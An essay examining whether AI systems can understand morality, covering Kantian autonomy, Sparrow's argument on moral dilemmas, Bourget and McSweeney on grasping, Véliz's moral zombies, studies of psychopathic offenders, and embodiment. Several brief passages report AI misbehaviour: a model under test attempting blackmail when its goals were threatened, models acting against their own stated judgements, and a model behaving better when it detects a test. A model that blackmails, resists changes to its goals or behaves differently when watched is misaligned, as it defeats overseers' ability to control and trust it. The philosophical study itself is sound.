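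Dishaw also describes the opposite case, in which someone reaches the wrong verdict but still understands a good deal. Anna, a journalist about to travel to a war zone, must either tell her parents, who will lose sleep worrying, or lie to them. She thinks it over carefully and decides to lie, and Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong decision. She cannot understand why telling the truth is right, since she doesn't believe that it is. Yet she has given weight to both the lie and her parents' worry, unlike her colleague Xavier, who is too excited about the trip to think of his family. A defender of Hills could say that Anna at least understands why lying is to some extent wrong. Dishaw replies that someone might respond to the right considerations without forming any belief of that kind.

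In Anna's case, if the patient's illness is hereditary and his daughter is pregnant, thoughtful people will disagree about whether the carer may tell her. A model that gives the minority verdict after weighing the promise against the risk to the child shows more understanding than one that gives the majority verdict because of a rule about medical records, so a test that scores only verdicts would rank the two models in the wrong order.

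Dishaw gives some minimal conditions for this practical understanding, though not a full account of it. The consideration must be true, and the person must be aware of it, think of it as mattering, and be disposed to use it correctly in deciding what to do. He imagines someone lying in bed on a Sunday, choosing between more sleep and a run. The person hears a removal van and remembers promising to help a friend move. The thought of sleep fades, and the person starts to wonder what to wear for carrying furniture. People can respond to a promise in this way without any theory of why promises bind.

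The same signs would show that a machine understands the carer's promise. It should plan around the promise before anyone asks it about ethics. It might take the diagnosis out of the summary the whole family can read, look for something truthful and kind to say to the daughter, and ask the patient whether he would like help talking to her.

### Whether a moral judgement must motivate

The weak-willed manager judges that he shouldn't raise the price and raises it anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can make a moral judgement without being at all motivated to act on it. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least some motivation. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from something other than the judgement, such as a desire to do what is right, which most people have but some lack.

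Michael Smith argued for internalism by pointing out that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation changes too. If a colleague persuades the carer that she ought to tell the daughter after all, the carer will become inclined to tell her. An externalist can explain this by saying that the carer always wants to do whatever is right, and now believes that telling is right. Smith objected that a good carer cares about the patient and his daughter themselves, not only about doing the right thing. Externalists reply that she can care about both, and that a general desire to do right is what someone needs when she discovers that she was wrong about what was right in a particular case.

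The main evidence against internalism is that some people seem to make moral judgements without being motivated by them. Examples include the amoralist and the depressed person who knows she ought to visit a sick friend but feels no inclination to go. Internalists usually answer that the amoralist does not really judge acts to be wrong, and means only that other people call them wrong. Many internalists weaken their claim to allow for depression. In Smith's version, someone who judges that an act is right is motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational.

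A strict internalist will say that a machine without motivation makes no moral judgements, whatever it writes, so it matters what counts as motivation. Semler points out that a popular account, named after David Hume, defines desire as a state that combines with belief to produce action. On this account, Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything. An internal state that reliably steered a machine towards keeping the promise could then be a desire. Other theories tie desire to pleasure, but Semler notes a difficulty for them, since if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the desire and the pleasure are different things. Philosophers who think that grasping is itself a conscious state will want more than a state that steers behaviour.

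The dispute also affects how people should interpret a machine's lapses. Language models sometimes say that they shouldn't do something and then do it. An externalist can hold that the model sincerely judged that it shouldn't do it but had too little desire to act on that judgement. A strict internalist who finds no trace of motivation has to conclude that the model made no such judgement. Until the dispute is settled, a lapse is clear evidence about whether a machine can be trusted, but much less clear evidence about what it understands.

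### Giving oneself the law

Immanuel Kant's followers set a higher standard. Kant held, as Korsgaard later did, that an obligation binds an agent only because she legislates it herself, which he called autonomy. She does so by asking whether she could will her maxim, the principle behind her act, as a law for everyone. The carer could not will that people break their promises whenever a relative is upset, because nobody would then confide in anyone. But if she worked this out and still kept quiet only because the hospital would sack her for talking, she would be acting in accordance with duty but not from duty.

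Many Kantians conclude that machines can't meet this standard. According to Erasmus University's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, Hui holds that a machine by definition can't legislate for itself, because it always follows rules that someone else has imposed on it. Sanwoolu (2025) argues the point more fully in *Kantian deontology for AI*. Kant's free agents are independent of causal determination and govern themselves by moral law. Sanwoolu argues that a machine can do neither, because its architecture, training objective and data determine what it does, so it can't act independently of them or will a law of its own.

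These arguments prove less than they seem to. *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) observes that people's values also come at least partly from outside them. We usually decide whether a person's values are her own by asking whether she endorses them on reflection and acts on them, and we can ask the same about a machine. A Kantian also can't disqualify a machine merely because its actions are causally determined, since Kant believed that human actions, considered as events in nature, are too. He thought that someone who knew enough about a man could predict his conduct as certainly as an eclipse. He preserved freedom by holding that the same man can also regard himself as belonging to an order outside nature. It is hard to see how anyone could check whether a machine, or another person, belongs to that order.

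Dieter Schönecker, a Kant scholar, argues from moral feeling instead. Kant thought that a human being with no moral feeling would be morally dead. Schönecker takes him to mean that people recognise the binding force of the moral law through feeling, above all through respect for it. He concludes that machines have no practical reason because they have no feelings, and that even a machine that tested maxims flawlessly would not recognise that it had to do anything. The argument depends on a contested reading of Kant. Others take respect to be the effect of recognising the law, in which case the recognition might occur without the feeling. The argument also depends on machines having no feelings.

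The philosopher Sasha Mudd appeals to a different part of Kant in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, a 2026 essay for the magazine Aeon. She starts with a computer scientist who told an audience that language models optimise and get better at it with experience, and that this is intelligence. Mudd hears in this Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions and only finds ways to get what people already want. In passages that Science and Culture quotes, she contrasts this with Kant's view that we can also use reason to ask "whether an end is worthy of us" and whether pursuing it treats other people as mere tools. She adds that a rational being can act for the sake of a future it has imagined and proposed itself, such as a repaired friendship. The program that maximises satisfaction scores illustrates her worry, because it never evaluates whether the family's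 satisfaction justifies a betrayal.

Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, admires the essay but disagrees with it, and points out that it omits Hume's moral sense. The complaint is fair, because Hume thought that people feel approval and disapproval when they consider a person's character, as well as calculating how to satisfy their appetites. Someone who doubts that reason can judge ends may still believe that people judge them in some other way.

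A system can also end up doing things it was not optimised to do. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, yet it produced people who question whether they should have children. Similarly, optimising a language model does not rule out its questioning a goal. It might learn to do so if that helped it to predict text or earn rewards. Researchers would need evidence to tell whether any model has learned this or has only learned to write as if it had. Another Aeon essay, which also starts from Kant and G. W. F. Hegel, agrees that freedom makes humans unique but proposes to understand freedom by analysing its parts. If freedom has parts, researchers can at least look for them one at a time.

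### Functional substitutes

Sanwoolu's conclusion is more favourable to machines than the argument about autonomy suggests. A child who tells the truth because her parents forbid lying does the right thing without being a full moral agent. A machine might likewise apply Kant's test without being able to legislate.

To apply Kant's test, a machine must first decide which facts to include in the maxim. Jonathan Dancy has complained that the test gives no help with this. For example, causing someone pain is wrong unless it is a legal punishment, and even then it is wrong if the court convicted the wrong person. Someone who left any of these facts out of the maxim would get the wrong answer.

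Sanwoolu answers that people choose the relevant facts by practical judgement. In one example, an agent has promised under duress to give Toby $5,000. On one reading of Kant, what she said was not a real promise, so the duty to keep promises doesn't apply. On the reading Sanwoolu prefers, she starts from the maxim that she should always keep promises. That maxim helps her see that the duress matters, and she revises it to allow breaking promises that someone has forced out of her. She then tests the revised maxim and finds that everyone could will it.

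Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have a functional equivalent of this judgement. A transformer uses a mechanism called self-attention to weigh each word in a passage against the others, which lets it distinguish the meanings of "lies" in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". Sanwoolu compares this with bringing a particular case under the right general rule.

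Sanwoolu also asked Google's Gemini to identify and test the maxim behind Harry's baking bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first suggested that Harry was willing to waste energy, and rejected that maxim. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, its answer included the possibility that Harry might be unable to afford a better oven. Sanwoolu counts this as simulated sensitivity to a relevant fact. But he admits that Gemini showed no respect for the moral law and reasoned mostly about consequences such as depleted resources, whereas Kant would have looked for a contradiction in Harry's will.

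This is weak evidence for a functional equivalent of moral judgement. A system could work out the meaning of every word in the patient's file and still miss that someone had bullied him into a promise. In the oven case, the prompt told Gemini to reason as a Kantian, and Harry's poverty came up only after a second request. The carer has to notice what matters without being told to look for it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make a stronger case in *Artificial Persons*. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens must be able to understand principles of justice, apply them, and act from them and not merely in accordance with them. Rawls included the last requirement because he was worried about citizens who comply while it suits them and would defect if the balance of power changed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that he therefore needed a commitment that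 holds up across circumstances, including those where defection would pay, although the requirement seems to call for a motive hidden inside the agent. On their account, the carer acts from her promise if she would also keep it when telling would be easy and profitable and nobody would find out.

On this account, machines may be easier to assess than people. Researchers can test the same machine on hundreds of versions of a temptation, which they can't do with a carer, but a machine that detects a test may behave better than usual. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that it would be unfair to demand proof of a machine's motives, since Kant thought nobody could be certain of having acted from duty even once.

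Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think current models already show considerable normative competence. The models can explain the main moral theories well enough to pass a graduate examination, and can pick out the morally relevant features of new cases. Their judgements vary less with the wording of a case than those of typical human subjects. They can also follow long documents that set out values and not just rules. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that people have rated models' moral reasoning below human level when the relevant features of a case are unclear, though at or above it when they are clear. They do not believe any current system has the full capacity Rawls described.

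Acting from a principle takes more than reliability under temptation. One mechanism that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would accept is software that monitors a machine and blocks actions that break its principles. Suppose the carer's phone blocked every message to the daughter that mentioned the diagnosis. The carer's silence would be perfectly reliable, but the promise would not be her reason for it. The phone would also go on blocking her messages after the patient had released her from the promise. Someone who acts from a promise resists temptation but also stops keeping quiet when the reason for silence has gone, so a machine would have to pass tests for both.

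### Whose dilemma it is

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that all these proposals misunderstand what a moral problem is. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who argues that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. In Sparrow's example, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another decade in poorer health. If they stop, he will die and his organs could save three people. Adam can't decide, so he installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly.

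Most readers will probably feel that Adam has gone wrong. Yet nobody would criticise Brian for using an app to work out the interest on his mortgage, or Charles for taking a garage's word for what is wrong with his car. Sparrow's explanation is that anyone could do Brian's sum for him, because the same reasons apply to anyone doing the calculation. Adam's decision is his own, and if it turns out badly he will feel remorse for what he did, not for what the app did.

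Sparrow thinks that how Adam reasons is part of whether he gets the answer right. In ethics, he says, being shallow or sentimental is itself a way of being mistaken, not just a cause of mistakes as carelessness can be in mathematics. He doesn't mean that moral answers are a matter of opinion, since Adam can't make his choice right by approving of it.

Sparrow makes a similar point about advice. Two people can say the same sentence to Adam, and only one of them may be worth listening to, perhaps because she once had to make such a decision herself and it shows in her face and voice. A machine has not lived a life that could give its words this authority. It also has nothing at stake in its own decisions. Sparrow thinks they could be decisions *for* the machine only if it made sense to suppose that guilt might blight its life or forgiveness transform it. He can barely imagine this, and suspects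 we would no longer be sure such a thing was a machine.

Gogoshin replies with another version of the story. Adam has an AI companion, Hal, that has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide and time is running out, so he accepts Hal's offer of advice, knowing that he alone will be responsible. Gogoshin doesn't think this Adam deserves criticism, and most people would probably agree. On moral authority, Sparrow remarks that words that are profound from a moral exemplar are banal on a tea towel. Gogoshin answers that someone might read a tea towel, think about it, and rightly decide to take it seriously.

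Gogoshin also doubts that dilemmas are the right cases to examine. Most wrongdoing comes from selfishness, impulsiveness or inattention when the right answer is clear enough, and a machine might follow its own advice more easily than a person does. Remorse may be how people learn to care about what they do, but a machine might detect what matters and be moved by it in some other way.

The story of Hal shows that a machine can help someone think, which Sparrow could accept, since he allows that books can. It does not show that Hal understands anything moral. Hal predicts what Adam would choose, so it would give a callous man callous advice, and Gogoshin grants that Hal may have no values of its own.

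Sparrow's argument is also limited because people often understand obligations that aren't their own. The colleague who takes over the carer's shift can understand exactly why she must not tell the daughter, even though neither the promise nor the remorse is his. A machine might likewise understand the carer's obligation even if no dilemma could be its own. Sparrow's argument is stronger when the assistant program itself has told the patient that it will keep his secret. If it then tells the daughter, Sparrow would hold the people who built or used it responsible, and on his view it would make no sense for the patient to forgive the program.

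## Third standard: conscious experience and feeling

The carer could explain her promise, apply it to new cases and plan her day around it without having taken in what a betrayal would be like for the patient. Suppose a friend then reveals something she said in confidence. She already believed that betrayal hurts people and could explain why, but she might well say that now she gets it. Some philosophers think she grasps this fact only now, and that grasping it consists in conscious experience. If they are right, a machine without conscious experience does not grasp moral facts, however well it explains them.

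### Believing something without grasping it

Everyone knows that life is short, but David Bourget's *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* suggests that most people don't fully grasp it, and that grasping it can make them reconsider how they spend their time. His earlier paper *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2015) illustrates the same distinction between knowing and grasping with the story of Jane, who has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. She quits for good after a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer. The colleague's illness gives her no reason to revise her estimate of her own risk, since she already knew that some of the smokers around her would probably get cancer.

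Colour is a purer case. Someone who has never seen colours can believe, on other people's word, that ripe tomatoes are red. Knut Nordby, who was completely colour-blind, wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics of colour and the physiology of the eye did not help him understand what colours are really like. Philosophers usually discuss an imaginary counterpart, Frank Jackson's Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees something red, she grasps what she previously only believed.

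Bourget explains that a person grasps a proposition by having it as the content of a phenomenally conscious experience. Jane had often thought that smoking was bad for her, but he calls that thought empty. People can also grasp things while asleep or thinking about something else, in the sense that they are disposed to have the right experience when it becomes relevant.

One objection is that Jane was just upset. Bourget accepts that emotions can change behaviour directly, but he thinks they often depend on grasping. Charities show donors photographs of one hungry child because these raise more money than statistics about millions. The donors feel sympathy for the child but not for the millions. Bourget finds it more plausible that they fail to grasp the statistics than that they are extremely inconsistent.

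This may give the donors too much credit. An official who has never pictured a hungry child, but who funds whichever programme saves the most lives, seems to respond to the moral facts better than someone who gives to the child in the photograph and forgets the rest. Bourget would say that the official knows these facts without fully grasping them. If that is right, grasping is not what people most need from an official, or from a machine doing the same job.

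### The inferential theory

The main alternative, the inferential theory, explains grasping by what a thinker can do with a thought. As Bourget states it, a thinker grasps a proposition to the extent that her thought of it has appropriate inferential connections to her other mental states. These include her intentions, because Jane could always list the dangers of smoking and failed only to go from there to a decision to stop. Hu's account of grasping is also inferential.

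Bourget first objects that nobody can say which inferences count towards grasping a proposition. Suppose that someone's grasp of a proposition is the share of its consequences that she can infer. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, and a finite brain can infer only a finite number, *k*. She can therefore infer at most *k* of the first *n* consequences, so her share is at most *k/n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The theory then implies that nobody grasps anything. If her grasp is instead the share she would infer if she were perfectly rational and knew all of logic, it is always 100%, so everyone fully grasps whatever they can think.

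This refutes the simplest way of counting, but an inferentialist could give more weight to the consequences that matter for the purpose at hand. The carer's promise entails that either she made a promise or the moon is made of cheese, but failing to notice this wouldn't count against her understanding. Being able to work out what happens if the patient releases her from the promise obviously matters. This standard is vague, as are most useful standards for judging what people understand.

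Bourget's other objection is that someone can draw all the right inferences without grasping. The Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. Bourget can infer from this that the Sun is bigger than his house and too big to use as a tennis ball, but what goes through his mind would be the same if the numeral stood for a number ten times larger. A colour-blind scientist might likewise draw more inferences about red than most people with normal colour vision can. Mary may even reason worse about colours just after her release, because seeing them distracts her, although her grasp of them has improved.

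These examples are persuasive about colours and sizes but less so about everything else, as one of Bourget's own cases shows. Sue, a philosophy student, can define supervenience but can't tell whether the existence of a god who exists necessarily would supervene on the number of stars. After years of training she sees that it would, because the existence of such a god never varies. The clearest improvement is in her ability to reason, and Bourget concedes that it isn't obvious what has changed in her consciousness.

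Bourget's most directly moral case is Annie, who loves animals and eats meat. She knows and can describe how farm animals live and how slaughterhouses kill them. One day she visits a slaughterhouse, sees the cows suffering, and resolves to become a vegetarian. The visit gives her an experience of suffering, but the fact that the cows suffer is different from the moral fact that she ought not to pay for it. On Bourget's definition, she grasps the moral fact only if it is also part of the content of her experience, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can experience wrongness. So his theory applies more easily to the facts that make acts wrong than to the fact that they are wrong.

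Bourget also thinks people can grasp both true and false propositions, so a propaganda film could help its audience vividly grasp that a harmless minority is dangerous. Someone who grasps a moral fact must therefore both have the experience and be right, and the experience can't show that she is right.

### Matching thought to experience

Having the experience may not be enough even for colour. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney imagines that Mary comes out, sees a tomato and is so overwhelmed that she has no idea she is seeing red. McSweeney also imagines someone who has read everything about agave plants in books without pictures. This reader can state how two species differ but can't tell them apart when she sees them. In both cases the person has the knowledge and the experience but doesn't connect them.

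McSweeney concludes that people grasp something by matching what they think about with what they experience, a mental act she calls fulfilment, after Edmund Husserl. Her main example is the video of a police officer murdering George Floyd in 2020. Many Americans who watched it already believed that police violence against black people was a serious wrong, and may have known what the video showed. She thinks that watching it let them connect those beliefs with an experience, and that their anger came from this better understanding. She adds that fully grasping such a wrong takes many acts of fulfilment, which may partly explain why many white Americans' reactions were short-lived.

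On McSweeney's account, a machine would need more than consciousness to grasp anything. Suppose a language model had experiences unrelated to the meaning of its words. It might, for example, feel something whenever it processed a long document but nothing in particular when it wrote about betrayal. It would then be like the reader who can't recognise an agave.

McSweeney also suspects that the two camps may be describing different things. She is interested in understanding *that* something is so, which she distinguishes from understanding *why* it is so. When she has the first signs of a migraine, she has a good grasp of the fact that she has them but almost no understanding of why. A machine could have all six of Hills's abilities, which concern understanding why, and still lack what McSweeney calls grasping. So neither theory refutes the other, and anyone who claims that a machine "understands"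 morality should say which kind of understanding they mean.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes a bolder claim, that without feeling there is no moral agency at all. She imagines zombies that give to charity, respect rights, insult and betray, but feel no guilt when they take a life and no joy when they save one. Algorithms, she thinks, already resemble these moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

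1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to her because she understands its moral significance.
3. To understand what it means to inflict pain on someone, an agent must have experienced pain.
4. Algorithms experience nothing.
5. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons and are not moral agents.

In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She says the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot and not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what it is like for one's arms to ache. She doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, only to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are.

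Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that algorithms can't assess the goals people set them. Neither claim fits current language models well, since they often change their answers or object to a task when someone points out a relevant fact. They may do so without anything mattering to them, but the argument for that has to rest on the lack of feeling, because their behaviour no longer clearly distinguishes them from beings to whom things matter.

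The third premise is plausible for cruelty but less so for promises. If the carer tells the daughter and the patient never finds out, he feels no pain, but the carer has still wronged him. Having felt pain doesn't obviously help anyone understand this. Véliz could reply that the carer still has to know what it is like to care about something, such as who knows one's secrets. That seems a better version of her argument, but it relies on the experience of caring rather than pain, and whether all caring involves feeling is part of the dispute.

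Raffaele Rodogno argues from the concept of wrongness instead. According to Semler, who criticises the argument, Rodogno holds that people can use the concept correctly only if they can tell when certain emotions are appropriate. He gives the analogy of a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colours that sighted people make, but she can't grasp how colours connect to moods such as calm or tiredness, because those connections depend on how the colours look. Similarly, Rodogno thinks people can access some aspects of morality only through moral emotions.

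Rodogno's argument uses two separable abilities, knowing when anger is appropriate and feeling angry. A good novelist or mediator can judge whether someone's anger is appropriate without feeling angry themselves. A machine might also judge very well whether the patient would be right to be angry with the carer, so Rodogno needs a further reason to think that only someone who has been angry could learn to do this.

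### Semler's replies

Semler considers four capacities that moral agency requires, and argues that an entity could have each of them without being conscious.

People often act without being conscious of everything they do, such as each press of the brake while driving. Intentional action requires more, including beliefs and intentions, but these need not be conscious either. For example, Kaitlyn acts on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she packs her passport for Zurich, although there is nothing it is like for her to believe it.

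Some philosophers would deny that a being with no consciousness could have even this belief. Kriegel sets out their argument in *Phenomenal Grounds of Epistemic Value*. Someone can believe that Bob Dylan won the Nobel Prize without believing that Robert Zimmerman did, though they are the same man. It is hard to see what makes an unconscious brain state a belief about Dylan rather than Zimmerman, since anything that tracks one tracks the other. On this view, the state is about Dylan because it is disposed to produce a conscious thought about him under that name. A zombie has no conscious thoughts, so it has no beliefs. Kriegel calls the argument debatable, and a functionalist can easily answer that the two beliefs lead people to say and do different things. But if the argument succeeds, an assistant program without consciousness does not even believe that it made a promise, so Semler's case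 fails at its first step.

Semler replies to Rodogno that Mary surely had the concept of red before she left her room, even if it was incomplete. The blind woman can also learn that blue calms people and why. Pain is a harder case because how it feels is so central to it, but Semler points out that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when someone else is hurt. A being that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this would be enough for such a being to know its obligations.

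Semler says that responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose, for example, that Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would not. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as counting against the short way, and be able to change his route because of it. Véliz says that an agent must also "feel the pull" of the reasons. Semler accepts that people often do, and that this helps them act quickly and well, but says they can also reason their way to the right act when their feelings pull the other way. Semler adds that if we learned that someone had made a series of sensible moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons.

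Semler adopts Hills's list for moral understanding and observes that every item on it is an ability to reason. She then argues against the idea that people understand the moral importance of an experience by extrapolating from their own. If someone who has been sad claimed to understand depression because of it, a person with depression could fairly object. People who have never been refugees can still see why it matters that someone is one. People can also understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

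Semler admits that all the people in these examples have felt something. Véliz can say that they know from their own lives what it is for things to go badly, and that this small amount of experience makes the rest of their knowledge intelligible. Semler answers that anyone who says this must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how a little pain of one's own could help with the rest of morality.

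Semler's first demand can be explained, at least in part. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can say what is bad about it. If a child asks why it is wrong to burn a cat, the explanation will soon include the fact that burning hurts. A being that had never felt anything could repeat this and add that animals in pain struggle to escape. But it would know that pain is bad without knowing what is bad about it, much as Eleanor learned from her friend that eating meat is wrong without learning why. The promise that the carer breaks without anyone finding out shows why Semler's second demand is harder to meet.

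The disagreement arises partly because the writers ask different questions. Semler asks what is enough for an entity to have obligations and be responsible for its actions. She accepts that a being without consciousness could not fully possess the concept of pain, and that its understanding might be less rich. Bourget and McSweeney ask what grasping is, and neither has to hold that people can be blamed for ignoring a fact only if they grasp it. A machine could therefore meet Semler's standard for moral agency without grasping anything in Bourget's sense.

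Véliz and Semler contradict each other, since Véliz denies that a being without feelings could have any moral reasons. But they also mean different things by a reason for an agent. For Véliz, a reason has to matter to the agent, and things matter only to beings that feel, while for Semler it has to play the right part in the agent's decisions. Thinking harder about zombies won't settle this, because Véliz and Semler agree that a zombie who had hurt someone could explain why that was wrong and offer compensation, and they still disagree about whether it would have understood what it did.

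### Offenders who lack moral feelings

Some people lack many of the feelings that usually accompany moral judgement. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, little guilt and a callous attitude to other people. As Semler reports, the philosopher Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which involves feeling it too. Psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. Aaltola takes their conduct as evidence that moral agency requires affective empathy.

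Whether psychopaths can tell right from wrong is partly an empirical question. James Blair tested it in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995) by comparing ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders, classified with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. The offenders heard stories about children who broke moral rules (such as by hitting another child) or conventional rules (such as by talking in class). Blair asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was and why, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that a teacher could permit talking but not hitting.

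The psychopathic offenders did not make this distinction. Unexpectedly, they tended to say that both kinds of act would be wrong whatever the teacher said. They also mentioned harm to the victim less often than the other offenders did. Blair suggested that they may have condemned both kinds of act to seem reformed. If so, their answers are poor evidence of whether they could tell the two kinds apart.

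Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl designed a test in which prisoners could not look good by calling every act wrong, and reported the results in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list were morally wrong independently of any rule, and asked them to pick these out. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but intelligence and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

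The later study is the better evidence, because it is larger and harder to game. It suggests that people with little guilt or empathy can often classify wrongs correctly. But that is a modest achievement, which a language model trained on enough writing about ethics could match. Neither study tests whether psychopaths grasp, in Bourget's sense, the wrongness of hurting someone. Blair found that they seldom mentioned the victim, which might be a sign that they don't, but they could also know about the harm and not care.

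Even a psychopath who fully understood morality would not show that a zombie could. Psychopaths feel pain, pleasure, boredom and anger, so they have the small amount of experience that Véliz requires. Studying them can show what happens when someone lacks particular feelings, but nobody can study a person who lacks all experience and still answers questions. A psychopath's failure to understand morality would also be hard to interpret. Semler notes that psychopaths have various problems in governing themselves rationally, which could explain their conduct without reference to empathy. And even if people need guilt or sympathy to learn about morality, a machine might not, since it may learn in another way.

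### A vulnerable body and a community

Some critics of machine morality think that machines lack a whole way of life, not only a kind of experience. The philosopher and legal scholar Andrej Zwitter argues in *The Embodied Ethics Alignment Problem of AI* (2026) that ethics grows out of human existence, by which he means having a body, being vulnerable, feeling emotions, living among others, seeking a good life and developing a character. *Gewissen lässt sich nicht installieren*, in the Austrian magazine Wiener, illustrates the idea with a child who says sorry because his mother is standing beside him. He feels what the word means only later, after he has grazed a knee and lost a friend who no longer wants to play.

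Zwitter grants that developers can train a system that has no body or community to produce ethically acceptable results, which he calls being ethical in a weak sense. He denies that such a system can be ethical in the strong sense, which requires real moral agency. When a model under test attempts blackmail because its goals are threatened, he attributes this to optimisation towards a goal rather than malice. He also warns that people who say an AI "wants" or "decides" something may lose sight of the humans responsible for it.

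This is a convincing account of how children become moral, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to become moral, just as the fact that birds fly by flapping doesn't mean that aeroplanes can't fly. Zwitter needs to show that a vulnerable body is part of moral agency itself, not just part of how people acquire it. Markus Gabriel, another philosopher, agrees that an AI does not lead a life and that mortality is part of a human one. But in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel* he says that a common AI system makes better moral judgements than many people do. He would let AI assist with decisions about how people want to live, but not take them over. Both philosophers could be right if good moral judgement doesn't require the kind of agency that Zwitter has in mind.

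Engineers could also give machines some of what they lack. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI will need a body to be fully intelligent, and that having one will lead it to share the foundations of human morality, such as coordination and sociality. The claim that full intelligence requires a body looks doubtful now that language models can do so much without one. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) sketches how a vulnerable body might lead to care. An agent that can die must work to stay alive, and to survive for long among other agents, it must understand their bodies and needs as well as its own. If it also treats whatever it can reliably control as part of itself, it can extend itself by giving others more power to act, which gives it a reason to look after them.

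This proposal for reinforcement learning experiments describes a kind of care that may not be very deep. The carer's patient is dying and can't extend anyone's power for long, so an agent that cared about others only as extensions of itself would have little reason to keep its word to him. Rawls had a similar worry about citizens who cooperate only while it benefits them.

It is also unclear how much of a community a machine needs. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that chatbots already have a social form of embodiment, because they interact with people over long periods and these relationships have ethical consequences. But Zwitter's child learned what "sorry" means partly by losing a friend. The assistant program has little to lose by betraying the patient, because the family can't shun it in any way that would hurt.

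Vulnerability is ambiguous. A robot whose battery is running down is vulnerable in that it will stop working unless it finds a charger. If ethics requires only this, engineers can supply it. If the robot must also mind stopping, and minding is a feeling, the argument from the body depends on the argument from consciousness. Zwitter's emphasis on character raises a similar problem. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) separates whether a machine feels anything from how its emotion-like states work and are organised. Its topics are what internal architecture would give a machine a real character, and how researchers could tell this from compliance that only looks stable. They could make progress on these questions without first settling whether the machine feels anything.

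### From consciousness to computation

Even if Véliz or Bourget is right that grasping a moral fact takes consciousness, it follows that no computer program could do it only if running a program is never enough for consciousness. Neither the story of Mary nor the moral zombie supports that further premise. The story of Mary shows at most that someone needs experience to grasp what colours are like. It doesn't show what produces experience, and philosophers and scientists are deeply divided on that question.

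Computational functionalists think that any system that carries out the right computation is conscious, whatever it is made of. On this view, the carer's brain is conscious because of what it computes, and a program could in principle grasp her promise by computing the same thing. Current language models might still fail this standard if they carry out the wrong computation.

Others hold that consciousness depends on living matter. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that people know some things are wrong because their central nervous systems let them feel pain, fear and loss, and that machines can never have that knowledge. The essay gives good reasons to think that feeling matters to human ethics, but weaker support for the claim that only a nervous system could produce feeling. A nervous system may produce feeling by processing information, which other things can also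 do. Bishop, who ties consciousness to metabolism, is more cautious and does not rule out an artificial kind. *Alignment Is Not Enough* holds that consciousness arises through a body's engagement with the world.

None of these views implies that a conscious carer does anything a computer couldn't reproduce. Even if her grasp of moral facts depended on metabolism, a computer might still be able to produce the same answers. Penrose makes the stronger claim, based on arguments from mathematics, that no computer could simulate conscious understanding.

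These positions also differ on what evidence would help. If functionalists are right, researchers could learn something about whether the assistant program feels anything by studying its computation, including any states that work like emotions. If consciousness depends on metabolism, studying the computation would not help answer the question, and researchers would do better to look at the machine the program runs on.

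## Checking whether moral judgement can be put into rules

An older doubt about machines, separate from doubts about consciousness, is that computers follow instructions and nobody has managed to write instructions for judging well. Some philosophers think nobody could, because no finite set of principles settles which non-moral facts make acts right or wrong. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, calls this the uncodifiability thesis and takes it to imply that nobody could finish listing the exceptions to ordinary moral rules. The thesis is compatible with supervenience, since two carers in exactly the same situation would still have the same duty.

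John McDowell argued in 1979 that moral judgement cannot be fully put into rules. He agreed with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He thought there would be cases, however subtle the code, in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". But he also thought a virtuous person could still see what such a case required.

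### When a promise stops counting

Jonathan Dancy reaches a similar conclusion, called particularism, by considering how reasons work. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, he holds that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, gives the example of returning something borrowed, which is usually good, but not if the lender had stolen it.

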